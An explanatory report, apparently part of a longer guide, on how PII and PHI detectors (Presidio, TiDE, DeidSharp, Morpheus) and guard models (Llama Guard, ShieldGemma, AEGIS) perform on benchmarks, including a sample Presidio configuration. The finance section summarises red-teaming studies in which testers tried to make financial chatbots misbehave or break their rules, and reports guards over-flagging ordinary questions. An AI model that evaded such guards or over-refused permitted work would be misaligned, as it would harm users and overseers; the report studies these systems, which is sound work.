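*PIIBench* (Jha, 2026) combined ten public datasets into one test of PII detection and ran eight published systems on it. Presidio, in its default configuration, had the highest F1 score, 0.1385. Its precision was 15.2% and its recall 12.7%, which, taken at face value, means it missed about seven in every eight identifiers.

The test set had 1,398 records with 3,383 labelled items, of which 873 were accounting tags, such as revenue or assets, from company filings. These tags aren't personal data, and Presidio doesn't look for them, but they explain only a little of the result. Jha's figures imply that Presidio flagged about 2,825 items, about 430 of them correctly. Without the 873 tags, the same output would give an F1 of 0.16. Removing the organisations, companies and miscellaneous names as well would raise it to about 0.18.

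Most of the problem is in the other 2,400 or so answers, which the test counted as wrong. An answer had to match the exact words and the exact label, and the ten datasets used labels differently. Jha merged more than 80 labels into 48, but kept PERSON and NAME as separate types. If Presidio marked a name as PERSON in a record that used NAME, that counted as two errors, a false positive and a miss. PERSON also included age, height and eye colour, which no name detector would return. The card number type included security codes and the names of card issuers.

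One source of the test data, a collection of Reuters news stories, labels only people, organisations, places and miscellaneous names, so a date that Presidio correctly found there counted as a false positive. This may partly explain why Presidio's F1 for dates was 0.13, with what Jha describes as high recall and low precision.

The results for simple formats are the most suspicious. Email addresses are among the easiest identifiers to match with a pattern, yet Presidio's F1 for them was also 0.13. It found none of the 23 card items, perhaps because made-up card numbers failed the checksum. Jha's table marks IBANs and IP addresses as not covered, although Microsoft lists recognizers for both. At least part of the score must come from how the test translated and matched Presidio's output.

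Jha later found a processing error in one of the ten datasets and rebuilt the test with 82 types. *Fine-Tuning Over Architectural Complexity* (Jha, 2026) reports that Presidio then scored 0.1421, so the error explains almost none of the earlier result. DeBERTa, a small language model that Jha trained on the corrected data, scored 0.6476 on the same 5,000 records. On the full test set, its average F1 for financial identifiers was 0.8763. Training examples therefore help a great deal, but DeBERTa had also learned the datasets' labelling habits, which Presidio could not, so a bank could not expect the same score on its own messages.

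OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a newer model trained to find PII, also did poorly on PIIBench. *Surprise Masking* (Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.325 for the filter, even when scored by character, which is more forgiving than requiring exact matches. Choosing a threshold on sample data from the benchmark raised the F1 to 0.513. The security vendor Protegrity notes that OpenAI reports an F1 of 0.96 for the same filter on PII-Masking-300k, a version of which is among PIIBench's ten sources. The scoring methods may differ, but such a large gap suggests that PIIBench measures agreement with its labels as much as the ability to find personal data.

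Mismatched labels and strict matching therefore probably explain much of Presidio's score, though Jha's figures don't allow an exact breakdown. The score is a poor estimate of how much data would leak, because mislabelling an account number as a phone number hardly matters for masking if every digit is hidden. *REDACT* (2026), which introduces a multilingual PII benchmark, warns that even high F1 scores often hide severe failures on particular types. A bank needs to measure recall for each identifier it handles, using the kind of text it processes.

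### A PII check as part of a score

PII checks usually mask or block text, but one at eBay also helps choose between drafts. When a buyer asks the card company to reverse a payment, the seller's side can contest the claim with a short written defence. *Compliance-Scored Best-of-N Guardrail Orchestration* (Sundar and Morabia, 2026) describes eBay's system for writing these defences from delivery records, messages and screenshots.

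The system first extracts text from any images and masks the identifiers it finds. A language model then writes several candidate summaries in parallel. A set of checks covers exposed PII, unsuitable content, the required format and the rules for disputes, and each check gives every candidate a mark between 0 and 1. The candidate's compliance score is the weighted average:

C = (w1g1 + w2g2 + … + wmgm) / (w1 + w2 + … + wm)

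Here g is the mark from each check and w is its weight. Once a candidate reaches a set threshold, the system stops and returns the best one so far. A typical run takes five attempts, finishes within 20 seconds and reaches 91% compliance.

Because the score is an average, a draft can leak personal data and still pass. If ten checks have equal weight, a draft that exposes an account number but passes the other nine scores 90%, and a system with a 90% threshold would accept it. A 91% compliance score therefore doesn't mean that 91% of summaries are free of personal data, and Sundar and Morabia give no recall for the PII check. It is also unclear what happens when time runs out, because a diagram sends low-scoring drafts to a human reviewer, while the published algorithm returns the best draft it has. A bank that copied the idea could keep the average for quality and reject any draft that fails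 the PII check.

Images add another source of misses. Reviewers of 70 cases disagreed most about text extracted from blurred or cropped images. A card number with one misread digit fails its checksum, as a mistyped one does.

The win rate was 45.7% across 659 disputes that used the new system's summaries, compared with 34.6% across 1,548 disputes in a comparison group. eBay did not assign the disputes at random, so the difference may reflect easier cases. Win rates also don't measure privacy.

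### Adding a recognizer for a local identifier

To detect Australian tax file numbers, a developer only needs to switch Presidio's own recognizer back on, in the configuration file or with a few lines of code. This is better than writing a new pattern because the recognizer includes the checksum. Each of the nine digits is multiplied by its weight (1, 4, 3, 7, 5, 8, 6, 9 and 10, in order), and the sum must be divisible by 11. The test number 123 456 782 gives 253, which is 23 × 11.

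*Protecting PII in Drupal AI* (2026), by the web agency Morpht, offers sample patterns for Australian government websites. Its pattern for tax file numbers lacks that test and accepts any eight or nine digits, with or without spaces or hyphens, so it would match the US routing number 021000021 and the date 20260314. Morpht calls its patterns illustrative and advises developers to test them. Its pattern for driver's licence numbers, which are also plain digits, requires a word such as "licence" just before the number.

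Other local identifiers need a new recognizer. Australian banks use a six-digit branch code called a BSB, which has no checksum and doesn't appear in Microsoft's list. An entry for it in Presidio's configuration file could look like this:

```yaml
- name: "BSB recognizer"
  type: custom
  enabled: true
  supported_entity: "AU_BSB"
  supported_languages:
    - language: en
      context: [bsb, branch]
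  patterns:
    - name: "six digits with hyphen"
      regex: '\b\d{3}-\d{3}\b'
      score: 0.1
```

The low score keeps Presidio from masking every pair of three-digit numbers, provided that the application's threshold is higher than 0.1. The developer then has to check that a nearby "BSB" raises the score above the threshold. Presidio creates only the pattern recognizers that the file lists, so a file containing only this entry would add detection of branch codes but silently drop detection of card numbers and IBANs.

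Sabnis tested five custom recognizers, including looser ones for card and Social Security numbers that accepted any number in the right format without validating it. Together with a lower threshold, they raised the number of identifiers found from 42 to 54 out of 55. But Sabnis designed them after studying the misses in the same 60 prompts, so they would probably find a smaller share of the identifiers in new messages. He also did not report how many harmless numbers the looser recognizers masked.

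## Clinical notes: record numbers, local names and diagnosis codes

A hospital's record numbers are as hard to detect as a bank's customer numbers. Clinical notes are also full of codes, abbreviations and surnames used as medical terms, which a detector can mistake for identifiers. If it masks them, the main model loses facts required for its answer. A hospital therefore has to know which identifiers a PHI detector misses and which clinical details it wrongly removes.

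### The 18 Safe Harbor categories

US privacy law gives hospitals two ways to de-identify health records so they no longer count as PHI. A statistical expert can determine and document that the risk of identifying anyone is very small, or the hospital can follow the Safe Harbor rule and remove 18 categories of identifier for the patient and the patient's relatives, employers and household members. The table groups the categories listed in eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, the online text of the regulation.

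| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
| People and places | Names; places smaller than a state |
| Time | Dates more exact than a year, and ages over 89 |
| Contact details | Telephone numbers; fax numbers; email addresses |
| Numbers issued to a person | Social Security; medical record; health plan; account; certificate or licence numbers |
| Belongings and internet use | Vehicle identifiers; device identifiers; web addresses; IP addresses |
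| Body and face | Biometric identifiers; full-face photographs |
| Everything else | Any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code |

According to HHS, the US health department, a record does not qualify as de-identified if it keeps even part of a patient's name or Social Security number, such as the initials or the last four digits. A hospital may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area those digits cover. It may also keep doctors' names.

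Items in the last category have no common format for a pattern to match. HHS's examples include the number of a clinical trial record and the occupation "current President of State University". A hospital also fails the test if it actually knows that the remaining text could identify the patient. The rule covers free text as well as database fields, and HHS admits that free text can be ambiguous. For example, "5/97" could be a date or a ratio. HHS lets an unexplained "Newark, NJ" stay in a note because it may have nothing to do with the patient's address.

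Researchers test PHI detectors against these categories, although Safe Harbor governs releasing records, not running chatbots. A chatbot may have to keep details that Safe Harbor requires removing. If a patient asks whether her next injection is due, the model needs the date of the last one.

### Identifiers, codes and shorthand

Suppose the hospital's chatbot retrieves this line from the record of the patient who asked about ibuprofen:

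> MRN 4821093. N18.4. CPT 10021 done. Old Colles fx. BP 130/85.

The first item is her medical record number, which the detector should mask. N18.4 is the ICD-10 (International Classification of Diseases) code for severe chronic kidney disease. 10021 is the CPT code for a needle biopsy; CPT codes describe procedures on US medical bills. The rest is ordinary shorthand for a wrist fracture named after the surgeon Abraham Colles and for a blood pressure reading.

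The two codes do not identify the patient, and Safe Harbor does not list them. But anyone who can link the line to her learns about her kidney disease. The detector should remove whatever links the line to her and keep the codes, because ibuprofen can harm people with kidney disease and the model needs the diagnosis.

Format does little to distinguish identifiers from clinical terms here. The biopsy code is also a Manhattan ZIP code, which Safe Harbor would shorten to its first three digits, 100. Billing systems often write ICD-10 codes without the dot, so N184 could match a loose pattern for licence numbers. A name-recognition model, such as the one Presidio runs alongside its rules, may label Colles as a person.

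In *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification*, Kuo, Soltan and colleagues (2025) tested nine systems on 3,650 records from a UK hospital group. AnonCAT, a purpose-built tool, caught 98.1% of names as supplied, but only 52.8% of record numbers and 23.6% of phone numbers. It did not recognise the format of the hospital's internal extensions and pager numbers. After the researchers adapted it and trained it on 365 local examples, it caught 91.1% of record numbers and 98.7% of phone numbers, but the share of names it caught fell to 78.5%, perhaps because the new training overwrote some of the old.

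Over-deletion can be just as severe. In *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025) ran Presidio without adjustments on 204 rheumatology referral letters. It found 76% of the sensitive words, but only 17% of the words it removed were sensitive. By their counts, it deleted about 18% of the harmless words. *TIDE 2.0* (Posada, Datta and Desai, 2026) cites a physician review in which most false positives changed the clinical meaning of the note. Small language models can be even less precise. In the UK test, Llama-3-8B caught 99% of identifying words, but fewer than 8% of the words it removed were identifying, and it deleted diagnoses and symptoms.

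A careful system can avoid most of this damage. *Surrogate Substitution Preserves PHI Detectability* (2026) tested three small language models on 250 case reports. De-identification changed their accuracy in identifying patients' broad ICD-10 diagnosis groups by no more than half a percentage point. Their accuracy in identifying age groups fell by 5 to 7 points when the software removed identifiers, and by 14 to 23 points when it replaced ages at random. Aghakasiri and colleagues warn that measures based on ICD-10 codes overlook changes to a patient's history, family status or employment, which can affect treatment.

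### Names that only the hospital's staff would recognise

A detector can cover all 18 categories and still not recognise "TCH" as Texas Children's Hospital. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) studied such local identifiers in 100 notes about 96 patients from the hospital's cancer service. Three trained annotators marked 5,322 identifiers, of which 72% were dates and 22% were names.

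Pattern matching alone found 57.4% of the identifiers, with a precision of 96.4%. Adding a general name-finder raised recall to 77.3% but cut precision to 34.4%, because it labelled medicines, diagnoses and body parts as names. Stanford's purpose-built detector, TiDE, caught every record number but only 48% of phone numbers. TiDE normally also checks a list of the patient's known identifiers, but the researchers switched this off so that all systems received the same input.

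The best of eight language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 96.0% of identifiers with a precision of 88.3%. Its instructions listed the 18 categories of identifiers with examples. Of the 211 identifiers it missed, 61 were local: 38 abbreviations of institutions, 15 names of buildings or facilities, and 8 codes for departments or clinics. Most models treated "TCH" as a clinical abbreviation.

The researchers then added four kinds of local identifier to the instructions: staff names next to their qualifications, pager and internal phone numbers, names and abbreviations of institutions, and names of buildings. With these instructions, Sonnet found 48 of the 61 local identifiers it had missed. It also deleted more clinical text, so a third version of the instructions added pairs of wrong and right examples for six things to leave alone: clock times, test results, doses, ages under 90, words for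 relatives, and clinical abbreviations. The model still had to redact anything truly uncertain.

| Sonnet's instructions | Recall, 100 notes | Precision, 100 notes | Recall, 10 relabelled notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 18 categories | 95.8% | 88.1% | 84.7% |
| With local identifiers added | 97.5% | 80.7% | 98.0% |
| With text to leave alone added | 96.9% | 82.9% | 98.1% |

The last column reflects gaps found in the reference labels. The language models had flagged 414 items that the annotators had not marked, and the scoring counted each one as a false positive. An expert examined 49 of these, covering 22 local terms, and confirmed that all were PHI. They included operating room codes and "TCH" itself, even though the annotators had been trained to look for local identifiers. Marking the 22 terms wherever they appeared in ten notes added 227 identifiers to the original 1,531. On those ten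 notes, Sonnet's recall with the plain instructions dropped from 97.2% to 84.7%.

Correcting the labels reverses the ranking, moving the plain instructions from the best F1 to the worst. A hospital that tests a detector against labels from its own staff could therefore choose the configuration that leaks more.

The effect is probably smaller than reported. Palacios and colleagues relabelled the ten notes where the models and annotators disagreed most, and added only terms that a model had already found. They also wrote the new instructions after studying the misses in the same 100 notes. The instructions did not help every model, since MiniMax M2.5 lost 14 points of recall when the local identifiers were added. On 49 neurology notes from the same hospital, which contained mostly standard identifiers, TiDE had the highest recall, at 97.6%.

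Sources disagree on whether a hospital's name is PHI. Palacios and colleagues argue that the law requires its removal, partly under the last Safe Harbor category. In *Morpheus*, a study of a Greek system, Rorris, Stanitsa and colleagues (2026) state that Safe Harbor does not require removal. The regulation does not list hospital names, and a name that thousands of patients share is hardly unique to one of them. But it can reveal the city, which the rule does cover, and it narrows the search for anyone who knows other facts about the patient. *DP-IPI* (2026) treats hospital and department names as indirect identifiers, which can identify a person in combination. Palacios and colleagues cite hospital data from Washington State that included the hospital, diagnosis and physician but no patient names or addresses. News reports were enough to match 35 of 81 named patients to their records. A hospital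 that leaves diagnosis codes in the text for its model therefore has good reason to mask its own name and those of its buildings.

### What each detector adds to a stack

Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, measured several combinations of detectors in an open-source toolkit called DeidSharp. The toolkit can run four main detectors in parallel:

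- A lookup compares the note with names, dates and numbers in the patient's structured record, much as a bank could look up its customer numbers.
- Patterns find dates, phone numbers, record numbers and other identifiers with a regular format.
- A clinical name-finder, trained on hospital notes and running inside Presidio, marks names and places.
- A language model on the hospital's own computer lists the identifiers it sees. The software searches the note for each one and discards any that the model invented.

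DeidSharp replaces everything that any detector flags, and it returns no text if a detector fails. Burkin compared five stacks on 1,307 nursing notes, 494 discharge summaries and 1,051 synthetic search queries. All five include the lookup, but the test data had no structured records for it to use. Each cell gives recall, precision and the share of ordinary text removed, in percent.

| Stack | Nursing notes | Discharge summaries | Search queries |
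|---|---|---|---|
| Recall first: patterns, name-finder, language model | 98.9 / 54.3 / 0.57 | 95.3 / 95.9 / 0.78 | 99.7 / 96.7 / 0.57 |
| Balanced: the same, but the language model reviews the name-finder's results | 98.2 / 70.5 / 0.26 | 94.9 / 96.7 / 0.74 | 99.7 / 99.1 / 0.24 |
| Balanced, one call: patterns, language model, and only places and organisations from the name-finder | 97.5 / 72.0 / 0.24 | 94.5 / 96.8 / 0.70 | 99.7 / 99.1 / 0.22 |
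| Precision first: patterns, language model | 96.5 / 83.2 / 0.15 | 94.0 / 99.3 / 0.61 | 99.6 / 99.6 / 0.14 |
| No language model: patterns, lists of names and places, name-finder | 88.3 / 43.0 / 0.85 | 91.6 / 94.8 / 0.42 | 99.7 / 95.3 / 0.86 |

The recall-first stack had a precision of 95.9% on discharge summaries and 54.3% on nursing notes, even though it removed a slightly larger share of ordinary text from the summaries. The difference in precision comes mostly from the base rate, since the summaries contained almost 60 identifiers each on average and the nursing notes fewer than one. For a hospital worried about losing clinical content, the share of ordinary text removed is more useful than precision.

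The search queries are the closest to what patients type into a chatbot, and every stack caught nearly all the identifiers in them. But a language model wrote the queries, so they are probably tidier than real messages.

These results depended on switching off some of Presidio's own recognizers. On a separate set of nursing notes that Burkin used for development, the patterns and Presidio with every recognizer on found 89.7% of the 844 identifiers, but only 4.9% of the flagged items were correct. Burkin switched off the general name-finder and the recognizers for web addresses and US licence numbers, which had produced most of the false positives. Precision rose to 55.0% and recall fell to 87.7%, a loss of about 17 identifiers. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) found the same weakness in a different system, where 99.4% of the messages flagged as having had a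 driver's licence number removed contained no such personal data. But web addresses and licence numbers are both Safe Harbor categories. DeidSharp's own patterns still look for web addresses, but a hospital that copied the change should check that something still catches licence numbers.

On the development notes, the language model alone found 95.6% of identifiers and the clinical name-finder found 87.0%. If their misses were unrelated, the two together would miss about 0.6% (4.4% × 13.0%). They missed 1.3%, so some identifiers were hard for both. The name-finder was still worth adding for places, since it found 19 of the 23 that the language model missed. Patterns added no measurable recall. Adding lists of names and places to the language model raised recall by 0.4 points but cut precision from 71.7% to 51.7%.

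The language model was useful as a reviewer only when there were limits on what it could reject. When it could reject anything the name-finder had flagged, it rejected real names of hospitals and wards. Once Burkin barred it from reviewing places and organisations, the review raised precision by 11.9 points but lost two identifiers. When the same model checked identifiers it had listed itself, it rejected so many correct ones that recall fell from 95.7% to 71.1%. Palacios and colleagues tested 14 designs with several models or several passes, and none had a better F1 than one pass with good instructions.

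Burkin built the toolkit, and the examples given to its language model drew on identifiers missed in the development notes, while the rival tools ran without adjustment. Both sets of clinical notes came from the same hospital and contained invented identifiers. An older rule-based tool, deid, found 97.3% of identifiers in the nursing notes, nearly matching the recall-first stack, but its developers had built it using those notes and given it lists of local names. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which was not made for clinical text, found only 32.9%.

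### The same detector at another hospital

TIDE 2.0, Stanford's successor to TiDE, had lower recall on notes from another institution. Its default setting combines a small trained classifier with a layer of patterns. Posada and colleagues trained the classifier on about 13,000 notes that a larger language model had labelled. They then tested it on 1,381 other Stanford notes and on i2b2 2014, a public set of 1,304 notes from a different institution. Recall was 0.88 at Stanford and 0.77 on i2b2. Precision was 0.88 and 0.87, so a hospital that checked only precision would not have noticed the drop in recall.

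The classifier's recall fell from 0.79 to 0.39 for hospital names, from 0.85 to 0.56 for phone numbers, and from 0.90 to 0.64 for record numbers and similar identifiers. These three types accounted for 56% of the overall drop. Posada and colleagues suspect that local names and formats are the cause, but they did not examine the missed items. Results from another detector, AIMI v1, support their explanation. It was trained on i2b2 and beat the Stanford classifier on that dataset for the same three types and for dates, although it did much worse overall.

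Part of the drop comes from strict scoring, much like PIIBench's, that requires both wording and category to match. The default setting covered 99% of identifying characters at Stanford and 95% on i2b2, regardless of category. Character coverage is closer to what a hospital would leak, and by that measure the exposed share still rose from about 1% to 5%. The pattern layer raised recall for record numbers and similar identifiers by about one percentage point on each set but left overall recall almost unchanged, so it did not prevent the drop.

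A detector used outside the setting it was built for can also delete more ordinary text. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026) reports that OpenAI's PII detector removed 11.5% of the ordinary characters in a set of primary-care notes, while a detector trained for Dutch clinical text removed 0.3%.

### How much clinical content survives

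Rorris and colleagues tested Morpheus, their layered system for Greek clinical text, on 500 synthetic discharge notes containing 7,937 identifiers and 6,747 clinical items, such as diagnoses, medicines and test results. They marked the clinical items as content that had to be kept, whereas most tests count a deleted drug name and a deleted "the" as the same error. Morpheus uses Presidio and a clinical name-finder for English text, and adds another name-finder, rules and lists of Greek hospitals for Greek. A dictionary of medical terms keeps Morpheus from mistaking those terms for people or places.

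Morpheus removed 96.6% of the identifiers, and no patient's own full name, date of birth, phone number or record number remained. Most leaks concerned the hospital, and Morpheus removed only 72.9% of hospital names. After processing, 42% of the notes still contained at least part of an identifier.

A final guard then scanned the outgoing text and flagged 2 of the 271 leaks, both phone numbers of relatives. The guard detects only items with a recognisable format, so it could not have caught a hospital's name. Seven of the leaks were of a type it was designed to find, but it missed five of them, two postcodes and three street addresses. Rorris and colleagues gave it no list of hospitals because a guard with the same list as the main system would have missed the same names.

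Morpheus altered 190 of the clinical items, or 2.8%. The losses were concentrated in words that look like names:

| Clinical item | Preserved |
|---|---|
| Diagnoses | 99.9% |
| Procedures | 99.3% |
| Clinical abbreviations | 98.6% |
| Test results | 98.3% |
| Medicines | 94.2% |
| Terms named after people | 80.2% |

The figure for medicines comes from the study's totals, which imply that 1,741 of 1,849 names were left unchanged. Every altered medicine name was written in Latin letters within the Greek text. Rates on real notes may be worse, because a language model wrote the test notes within fixed layouts.

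Morpheus replaces what it removes with realistic substitutes, so it can replace a medicine's name with the name of a person or a street without marking the change. Rorris and colleagues built it to extract data for research, where such an error loses one data point. In a hospital's chatbot, the same error could turn a question about two medicines into a question about one.

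## General guardrails tested on the rules of finance

The detectors in the last two sections search for particular words and numbers. A financial firm also has to control what its chatbot recommends, and matching patterns can't determine whether a recommendation is allowed, because the same sentence may be lawful from one firm and break the rules at another. Two studies tested general guardrails on this problem. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025), from the financial data and software company Bloomberg, tested four guard models on questions that people wrote while attacking financial chatbots. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guardrails on requests that a language model wrote from policy documents.

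### A harmless question that a broker cannot simply answer

Suppose a customer asks a broker's chatbot, "Should I buy SPY today?" SPY is a fund that follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The question involves no violence, hate or crime, and a friend could answer it freely. But if the chatbot says yes, the broker may have made a recommendation. US rules require a broker to act in a retail customer's best interest and to give customers fair, balanced information that provides a sound basis for judging the investment. A chatbot that has no information about the customer's savings can hardly meet that standard, and some brokers don't give advice at all.

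The same answer carries less risk at an investment adviser, whose business is advice, although the adviser owes the client duties of care and loyalty. But a software company whose chatbot recommends trades may become a provider of financial advice without meaning to.

Gehrmann and colleagues therefore started from what the law expects of each kind of firm and drew up a risk taxonomy of 14 categories. Four of them have little or no counterpart on general lists:

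- Financial services impartiality covers advice, such as whether to buy or sell, price forecasts and ratings. It also covers help with transactions, such as suggesting a broker.
- Financial services misconduct covers inside information, coordination between market participants, market manipulation and bribery.
- Confidential disclosure covers sensitive information that is not public, apart from PII.
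- Counterfactual narrative covers answers that rest on a false premise, but not the hypothetical cases that analysts use to explore a decision.

Most of the others are more familiar. They cover defamation, discrimination, offensive language, PII, attempts to break the model's rules, irrelevance and non-financial advice. Violence, weapons, drugs and self-harm, which take up much of a general list, share a single category called "social media headline risk" because they mainly threaten a financial firm's reputation. The last two categories adapt the rest to the country and the product. Slides from Bloomberg (2025) compare these categories with the general list of MLCommons, an industry group, which includes violent crimes, child sexual exploitation, weapons of mass destruction, self-harm and hate. The lists overlap, mostly because headline risk covers general harms such as violence, hate and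 self-harm, but they group the risks very differently.

The mismatch can also make a guard block too much. An analyst researching a company may need to know whether it has used child labour or faced class-action lawsuits. Gehrmann and colleagues point out that such questions could violate many general taxonomies, even though a finance expert would consider them appropriate.

### What four guard models caught

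The test data came from four red-teaming events, in which people deliberately tried to make financial question-answering systems misbehave. The systems generated answers from retrieved material such as news and company filings. The testers had backgrounds in security, AI engineering and finance, and all were trained in the taxonomy. For most questions and answers, at least three annotators voted on the label and the majority decided. Two subject experts labelled 2,337 examples with only the taxonomy as a guide. The data contained 10,400 questions, 5,898 of them unsafe, and 7,340 answers, 772 of them unsafe.

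Because red-team questions are unusual, subject experts also wrote 649 ordinary business questions that the systems should answer and a good guard would not flag.

Gehrmann and colleagues tested the original Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3, NVIDIA's AEGIS (which builds on Llama Guard), and Google's ShieldGemma. They ran each guard once with its default prompt and once with an expanded prompt that described the missing financial categories. The table gives the percentage of unsafe questions that each guard flagged with each prompt, in that order.

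| Category | Unsafe questions | Llama Guard | Llama Guard 3 | AEGIS | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial services impartiality | 930 | 1 → 1 | 32 → 35 | 5 → 16 | 0 → 73 |
| Financial services misconduct | 597 | 23 → 19 | 37 → 43 | 43 → 56 | 16 → 55 |
| Confidential disclosure | 692 | 1 → 2 | 14 → 15 | 4 → 8 | 1 → 24 |
| Counterfactual narrative | 287 | 4 → 1 | 16 → 18 | 13 → 21 | 5 → 26 |
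| PII | 701 | 1 → 0 | 41 → 38 | 6 → 7 | 0 → 41 |
| Defamation | 326 | 2 → 0 | 5 → 5 | 12 → 20 | 10 → 15 |
| Social media headline risk | about 1,050 | 23 → 1 | 26 → 25 | 46 → 49 | 40 → 42 |
| Attempts to break the model's rules | 1,687 | 4 → 1 | 17 → 18 | 12 → 17 | 4 → 20 |
| Irrelevance | 454 | 6 → 0 | 11 → 9 | 13 → 16 | 7 → 7 |
| Offensive language | 46 | 20 → 0 | 15 → 15 | 43 → 52 | 30 → 50 |
| Discrimination | 10 | 10 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 50 → 60 | 20 → 20 |

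These figures are generous, because a flag counted even if the guard named the wrong category. AEGIS, for example, has no category for financial misconduct but flagged 43% of it, probably because fraud and bribery resemble crimes on its list.

With default prompts, detection of the 930 impartiality questions ranged from 0% to 32%. Llama Guard 3 detected the most, and it was the only one of the four whose own list covered specialised advice. Almost every guard missed the question about SPY in both versions.

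A missing category explains many of the low scores, but not all. Llama Guard 3 has a category for defamation, yet it flagged only 5% of defamatory questions. All four guards cover violence, crime or similar harms, but none flagged even half of the headline-risk questions. The developers of Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and AEGIS reported F1 scores of 0.94, 0.83 and 0.76 on their own test sets. On headline risk, where Gehrmann and colleagues required the guard to name the right category, the scores were 0.34, 0.55 and 0.58.

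Some of that drop comes from Bloomberg's broad definition. One of its examples of headline risk is a question about who would win a cage match between two named people, which few general guards would be designed to block. Gehrmann and colleagues accept that definitions differ but, after reading samples, conclude that this doesn't explain most of the drop. The guards generally caught questions that closely matched their original lists, such as questions about violence or racial discrimination.

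The guards did even worse on answers. With default prompts, none caught more than 12% of the 772 unsafe ones. Unsafe answers tend to be long and nuanced, and some are unsafe only because of the question they answer. A reply that a certain company "is great at that" looks harmless unless the reader knows that the user wanted help avoiding audits. The answers in this sample may also have been harder to catch because the systems' built-in guardrails had already blocked some replies.

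### Writing the missing rules into the prompt

A guard model's categories are listed in its prompt, so the obvious fix is to add the missing ones. The next table compares the default and expanded prompts, in percent.

| Guard | Unsafe questions flagged | Precision on questions | Unsafe answers flagged | Ordinary business questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 7 → 2 | 95 → 97 | 1 → 0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
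| Llama Guard 3 | 22 → 23 | 91 → 89 | 12 → 13 | 0.2 → 5.2 |
| AEGIS | 17 → 22 | 88 → 88 | 11 → 12 | 0.5 → 0.8 |
| ShieldGemma | 10 → 35 | 92 → 79 | 2 → 25 | 0.0 → 32.8 |

The gap remained. Llama Guard 3's recall on questions rose by one percentage point, but its false positives on ordinary questions rose from about 1 in 649 to about 34 in 649. The original Llama Guard got worse even at the task it was built for, and its detection of headline risk fell from 23% to 1%. AEGIS improved slightly, with little downside.

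ShieldGemma's detection of impartiality questions rose from 0% to 73%, but it also flagged a third of the ordinary business questions, almost the same share as it flagged of the unsafe ones. Its published precision implies that it flagged only about 12% of the safe questions from the red-teaming events, many of which were odd or off-topic. The expanded prompt seems to have made it flag questions because they were about finance. If a broker's chatbot received 10,000 questions, 100 of which broke the rules, ShieldGemma would at these rates stop 35 of those 100 and about 3,250 of the others.

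Gehrmann and colleagues suspected that the guards had learned the categories used in their training and could not pick up new ones from a description. A later paper from the same group, *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training* (Liu, Baldini and colleagues, 2026), supports this. It found that Llama Guard and ShieldGemma overfit the policies they were trained on, even though developers can change the definitions in their prompts. The guards have largely memorised what "unsafe" meant during training, and new definitions only partly override it.

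The wording of the new categories may also have contributed. Gehrmann and colleagues print only one sample, the impartiality category for AEGIS. It forbids help with transactions, such as suggesting brokers or trading strategies, but doesn't mention advice on whether to buy, sell or hold, although the taxonomy does. A guard that followed this text literally could let the SPY question through. The expanded prompts also added nothing on discrimination, irrelevance or attempts to break the model's rules. The experiment therefore shows that a short description doesn't fix these four guards, but a more careful one might have done somewhat better.

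### Nineteen guardrails on financial crime

Poly-Guard covers eight fields: social media, human resources, finance, law, education, code, cybersecurity and general regulation. Kang and colleagues built it from more than 150 policies. (An unrelated guard model for 17 languages is also called *PolyGuard*.)

The finance part draws on five documents, from the Alan Turing Institute, the Bank for International Settlements, the OECD, the US Treasury and FINRA, which oversees US brokers. OpenAI's o4-mini model read each document two pages at a time and wrote rules about what a chatbot must not help with. It then wrote five malicious and five harmless requests for each of the 706 rules, 7,060 in all. Kang and colleagues also had the malicious requests reworded to sound well-meaning, because the originals were too obvious.

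Poly-Guard instructed o4-mini to ignore routine compliance, such as checking customers' identities or making suitability disclosures. It therefore tests for financial crime, including fraud, money laundering, insider trading and sanctions evasion, but not for breaches of the everyday rules that make the SPY question a problem. A plain request for investment advice could appear among its harmless examples.

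The table shows the finance results for 13 of the 19 guardrails. The false positive rates are averages across the five documents, weighted by each document's number of requests.

| Guardrail | F1 | Recall (%) | False positive rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Content Safety | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| OpenAI's older moderation API | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0 |
| OpenAI's newer moderation API | 16.6 | 9.1 | 0.1 |
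| Llama Guard 1 | 23.7 | 13.5 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 49.6 | 49.0 | 47 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 58.5 | 60.6 | 45 |
| Bedrock Guardrails | 64.1 | 53.0 | 12 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 64.6 | 82.8 | 75 |
| Aegis Defensive | 75.4 | 60.9 | 0.3 |
| "LLM Guard" with GPT-4o | 85.9 | 75.6 | under 0.1 |
| WildGuard | 86.5 | 77.1 | 0.5 |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 90.4 | 86.0 | 5 |

The F1 scores can mislead. Half of the requests are malicious, so a guard that flagged everything would score 66.7 out of 100, more than Bedrock or Llama Guard 2. Those two have nearly equal scores, but Llama Guard 2 blocked three-quarters of the harmless requests and Bedrock about one in eight. Llama Guard 3 flagged almost the same share of harmless requests as of malicious ones, so it did little better than chance on this test.

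A likely reason for the Llama Guard models' false positives is the category for specialised advice, which in Llama Guard 4 covers even correct answers. Llama Guard 1, which had no such category, flagged none of the harmless finance requests. Llama Guard 2 caught 82.8% of malicious requests in finance and 86.6% in law, but only 31.4% in education. This pattern would make sense if the guard often flagged requests because of their subject rather than the crime involved. The advice category might also explain why Llama Guard 3 flagged almost none of Bloomberg's ordinary questions, which asked for information or analysis that the firm's systems were meant to provide.

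OpenAI's newer service rarely raised a false alarm but missed ten of every eleven malicious requests. Its F1 ranged from 2.8 to 75 across the 16 risk categories from the FINRA document. Its category for illicit acts may cover only the financial crimes that look like ordinary crimes.

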